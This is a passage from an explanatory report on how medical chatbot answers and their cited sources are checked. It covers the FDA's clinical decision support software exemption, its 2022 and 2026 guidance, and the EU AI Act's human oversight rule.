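| GPT-4 with web search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
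| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links, but nearly half of the answers still had at least one unsupported statement, partly because GPT-4 with search listed no sources for more than a fifth of the questions. Of the answers that did list sources, roughly two-thirds (54 of 80) had support for every statement. Close to 80% of answers were fully supported for questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, compared with about 30% for questions based on Reddit posts, which are more like what patients ask.

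Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4's verdict matched their majority verdict 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. Doctors also checked 110 statements from the search version that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported and agreed with 105 of those verdicts. An overly strict grader is therefore unlikely to explain the low support rates. If anything, the scoring rule is generous, because it counts a statement as supported if any source in the list supports it, and a reader who opens only the link beside a sentence may find less support.

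The models are from early 2024, but a newer one still made many citation errors. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked references for orthopaedic recommendations against the PubMed database and found 49.34% fully correct. The study calls this an upper bound on reliability because it did not check whether the papers supported the advice. But it also counted small typing errors as mistakes, even though a reference with a misspelt name can still lead to the right paper. The share of useful references could therefore be higher or lower than 49.34%.

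### Supported statements and unsuitable advice

Wu, Wu and colleagues measured whether sources supported each medical claim, not whether the claim was true, because even experts can disagree about that. They point out that a system could get a perfect score by copying sentences from its sources, even if those sentences were out of date or true only for other patients.

In Draelos and colleagues' study, someone asked how to lower their blood pressure quickly, and Gemini suggested eating more foods rich in potassium. A reader could easily find a respectable page that says the same, so the advice would pass a source check no matter who asked. But it could harm people who have chronic kidney disease or take certain medicines, because they have trouble getting rid of potassium, and too much can stop the heart.

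Following a link can still teach a lay reader a good deal. *Prompt matters*, a study of answers about a urological condition, sorts the outcomes into four groups, according to whether the link leads to the intended source and whether the source it reaches contains the claim. A reader needs little medical knowledge to tell whether a page opens and mentions the claim. They can also see who published it, when, and for which country and age group. The country matters because, on average, more than 90% of the links in the SourceCheckup test came from the United States. Access is less of a problem, since only 3% to 7% of working links led to paywalled sites.

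Judging whether a source is reliable may also be easier than judging the advice. In *ChatGPT Versus DeepSeek for Breast Cancer Information Retrieval*, experts agreed almost perfectly about which of the cited sources were reliable, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.94. The models' ratings agreed less well with the experts', with kappas from 0.60 to 0.80. Experts may agree because they rely on features such as the publisher and the type of study, which a patient could learn to look for. But the study didn't test patients, and Peng and Feng note that users may lack the time, language skills or database access for such checks.

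Some newer methods try to combine these checks. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) records both whether a source supports each part of an answer and whether the source is credible, so a claim supported only by a poor website no longer passes. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* breaks answers into single facts so that each can be traced and corrected. Neither method can detect that an answer left out a warning, because both check only what the answer says.

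### One answer, four checks

Suppose a woman with kidney disease asks a chatbot how to lower her blood pressure. It says that celery juice works as well as prescribed tablets (a false statement), recommends potassium-rich foods with a link to a supporting page (a poor fit for her kidney disease), and doesn't mention that a very high reading with chest pain needs emergency care (an omission).

| Method | False claim about celery juice | Missing emergency warning | Potassium despite kidney disease |
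|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric with a model grader | Caught if a criterion covers it | Caught if listed | Caught if the physician wrote the rubric with kidney disease in mind |
| List of actions rated for this patient | Caught if replacing the tablets is on the list | Caught if listed | Very likely caught, if specialists knew of the kidney disease |
| Physician reading freely | Probably caught | Caught if the physician notices the gap | Caught if the physician knows or asks about her kidneys |
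| Source check | Caught if no cited source supports it | Missed | Missed |

The first two methods require a physician to have prepared for the question, so they are useful for comparing models but not for checking a new answer in a clinic. Physicians there read the answer freely and look at sources instead. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said they relied on their own knowledge and gut feeling, reread the answer, asked the model further questions and looked at its references. A physician in the Netherlands said "you have to use your own gut". Gut feeling may catch an error like the celery juice, but it is less likely to catch a missing warning.

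A patient at home has even fewer options. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* describes a manual way to check an answer but says patients and clinicians are unlikely to use it routinely. It compares this method with asking a model to check the answer's facts and look for contradictions. The celery claim might fail such a check. The potassium advice is true in general and contradicts nothing else in the answer, so it would probably pass unless the woman mentioned her kidney disease.

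She could also search for who should avoid extra potassium. A page on this would probably mention kidney disease, and she would need no medical training to see that the warning applied to her. Someone with undiagnosed kidney disease could read the same page and still need a blood test to find out that the advice was dangerous for them.

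## A legal test: whether a clinician can review the basis of the advice

Under US law, whether a program is a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

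### The four conditions

The exemption is one long sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. FDA divides it into four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns or signals from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
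3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

The first two conditions concern what goes into the software. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), counts a single potassium result in a patient's record as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses a photograph of a mole fails the first condition however well its output is explained, so the classifier in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, which came with heat maps and written explanations, would not qualify.

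All four conditions depend on what the software is intended to do. A developer can meet the fourth by designing and labelling a product so that a professional could review its advice. The exemption does not depend on whether professionals review it or how many errors they find.

Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services bring exempt software back under device regulation after finding that its use is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish the finding and the evidence, and allow at least 30 days for comments. The factors to consider include how severe the harm could be and whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice.

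### Professionals, not patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers remains a device. *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022), a presentation by two FDA officials, bases this on the third condition, which mentions only health professionals. FDA adds that it supports wider access to safe and effective tools for patients, but gives no separate reason for treating patients differently from health professionals.

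The likely reason is that the exemption relies on the user to catch mistakes. When deciding whether to withdraw it, the Secretary must also consider who will use the software and whether that person is a health professional. This fits the evidence that lay people often accept doubtful medical answers, although physicians miss many errors too.

FDA's first draft of the guidance, titled "Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software" and released in 2017, covered tools for both clinicians and patients. The final version, from 2022, left out tools for patients and caregivers, as the National Law Review notes. FDA now refers developers of those tools to its other software policies. Under some of these, it chooses not to enforce the device rules for products it considers low-risk, so a health app for patients can meet the legal definition of a device without FDA having reviewed it.

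"Health professional" here includes anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, such as a dentist, a pharmacist or a clinical social worker. A licence does not make someone an expert on every question the software might answer. FDA partly addresses this by asking developers to name the intended user, and in its examples of exempt products, FDA assumes that this user has the time and training to understand the sources.

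### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The law does not specify what a product must show its users. FDA explains its interpretation in nonbinding guidance. It published the first final version in September 2022, replaced it on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), two lawyers who advise device companies, note in their comparison, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, that FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

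| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Intended use, inputs, logic or methods, data, validation results, and gaps in the patient's information | Much the same list, but with a more general summary of the method and the most useful information first |
| Urgent decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth; FDA's examples still say that they fail the third too |
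| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Can still fail, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Automation bias | Mainly under the third condition, with single answers and urgency as causes | Under the fourth condition, with urgency as the stated cause |

FDA (2022) asked developers to describe their software's inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation in plain language. A description of the data, for example, lets a physician judge whether the software was tested on similar patients. Gonzalez and Newberger write that these requirements seemed almost impossible to meet, partly because developers also wanted to protect trade secrets. The new guidance asks for a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail that suits the user, and warns against information overload.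 A shorter explanation could improve checking because a busy physician is more likely to read it, but a developer could also leave out the detail that would have exposed a mistake.

**Urgent decisions.** FDA does not accept that software for urgent decisions meets the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. In 2026 it removed urgency from its general account of the third condition, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that this makes no practical difference because software has to meet all four. They find it less clear what counts as urgent. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can avoid enforcement. FDA does not say where the line falls between the two. Software designed for routine work can also encounter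 emergencies, for example when a parent sends a message about a child with ketoacidosis to an ordinary inbox.

**Single recommendations.** In 2022, FDA reasoned that professionals are more likely to accept an answer when it is the only one they see than when it is in a list of options, but it dropped this argument from the 2026 version. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software with a single recommendation as potentially exempt. FDA's wording is narrower: such software can still fail the third condition, but FDA chooses not to enforce the rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA could later change its mind. The same policy now covers some risk scores, which FDA had said in 2022 would fail the third condition.

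The exception applies only when there is a single appropriate option, which a physician may need to check. One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Allergies are not among those inputs. A physician who reads the list of inputs could notice this and check for an allergy, but the drug's name alone would not prompt them to.

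Both versions warn that automation bias can lead professionals to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no advice appeared. FDA supports the claim that urgency makes this worse with only a 2004 conference paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which Cooley objects predates the widespread use of smartphones. The wider concern does not depend on that paper, because Lyell and colleagues found automation bias in a prescribing experiment in 2017. But physicians have also missed planted errors in cases that were not live emergencies, so excluding urgent decisions addresses only part of the problem.

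### Two invented products

Suppose two programs advise a family physician on drugs for a 62-year-old man with type 2 diabetes. His latest blood test shows a kidney filtration rate of 38, well below normal. Metformin is a common first drug for diabetes, but its American label recommends against starting it when this rate is between 30 and 45.

Product A lists several drugs in order of preference and advises against metformin. It shows the result of 38 and the date of the test, links to the relevant passages of metformin's label and a treatment guideline, and explains how the patient's result matches them. It warns that a urine test is missing from his record. The software's own labelling describes the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and how the developers built and tested it.

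Product B tells the physician to start metformin. It explains that the drug is inexpensive, has a long safety record and rarely causes low blood sugar by itself. It gives no sources and does not show which parts of the patient's record it used.

| Condition | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it, because it uses individual test results | Meets it if it uses only similar information |
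| Medical information | Meets it | Hard to confirm without knowing its sources |
| Recommendations to a professional | Meets it with a list of options | Probably fails, because it directs the physician to one treatment |
| Basis open to review | Probably meets it | Fails |

Product B could not rely on FDA's policy for single recommendations, because other drugs are available and the product fails the fourth condition. Everything in its rationale is true of metformin in general, but none of it shows whether the software accounted for the man's kidney function. A physician who remembers the kidney limit could still catch the error, but the product would not help.

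Adding a few citations might not be enough to meet the fourth condition. In one of FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails even though its developer discloses its purpose, its users and its training on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Professionals still can't see which information it took from the patient's record, which factors most influenced the recommendation, or enough detail about the data behind the software. In another example, software for choosing a depression treatment fails partly because it does not identify the studies that best match the patient.

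Chatbots have a further difficulty with the third condition because users can ask almost anything. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that nothing stops a user from asking about a particular patient and getting a single diagnosis. FDA's guidance does not discuss chatbots and mentions AI only as one of several methods that a developer might disclose.

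Failing the test makes Product B a device but does not ban it. FDA can require its developer to show that it is safe and effective. Product A can go on sale without that review, even if it makes mistakes. For example, it might recommend metformin based on a two-year-old filtration rate of 72 and correctly cite the guideline. The date on the screen would let a physician catch the error, but only if the physician looked at it.

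### Being able to review and reviewing well

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, argued for the rule as the bill went to the Senate in 2016. In Health Data Management's *21st Century Cures Act clarifies FDA regulation of software*, he called it a "common-sense notion" that software merely supports a physician who can double-check the basis of its advice. He also said companies needed to know in advance which products FDA would regulate, because regulation affects how much a product costs and how long it takes to develop.

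Useful software might arrive later, or not at all, if every product needed FDA review. Drug interaction alerts are among the functions that can be exempt, and correct alerts greatly reduced missed errors in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. Misleading alerts increased them, so the benefit depends on the software being correct.

Some critics thought FDA was regulating too much. Senator Bill Cassidy said in April 2024 that the 2022 guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Critics complained that FDA had added conditions that arguably had no basis in the law, as summarised in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). The exemption does not mention urgency or the number of options. FDA inferred these limits from the words "supporting" and "independently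 review".

The opposite objection is that a physician who can review advice may not review it well. Docnotes' *clinical decision support* (2026), a blog post, accepts the principle behind the rule but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that "automation bias is real". Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry about risk scores and likely diagnoses from software that nobody has properly validated.

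The experiments with draft replies and skin images support this objection. Physicians missed errors in the drafts that they could have caught by checking the patient's message, and good explanations sometimes supported wrong diagnoses.

FDA partly addresses this. It excludes urgent decisions, asks developers to show missing or unexpected data, and says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their product meets the fourth condition. These tests could measure professionals' detection and false alarm rates, but FDA sets no required level for either.

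Suppose Product A makes 5,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Physicians would follow 10 of the wrong recommendations if they caught 90% of the errors, and 70 if they caught 30%. The product could qualify for the exemption in both cases, because it shows physicians the same information.

Device regulation could reduce the number of errors physicians need to catch, because FDA can require evidence that the software is accurate, but it would not make physicians better at catching them. The exemption is therefore easiest to defend for software whose mistakes are rare or easy to see, and harder to defend when the advice is persuasive and finding the error takes specialist knowledge.

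### The European approach

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and this oversight does not exempt them from regulation. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias".

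The article applies to AI in medical devices that need an assessment by an independent body. These rules were due to take effect for such devices in August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to August 2, 2028. The amendment took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 is more explicit about the problem than the American exemption is, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it, because a warning did not prevent it among the students Lyell and colleagues studied.
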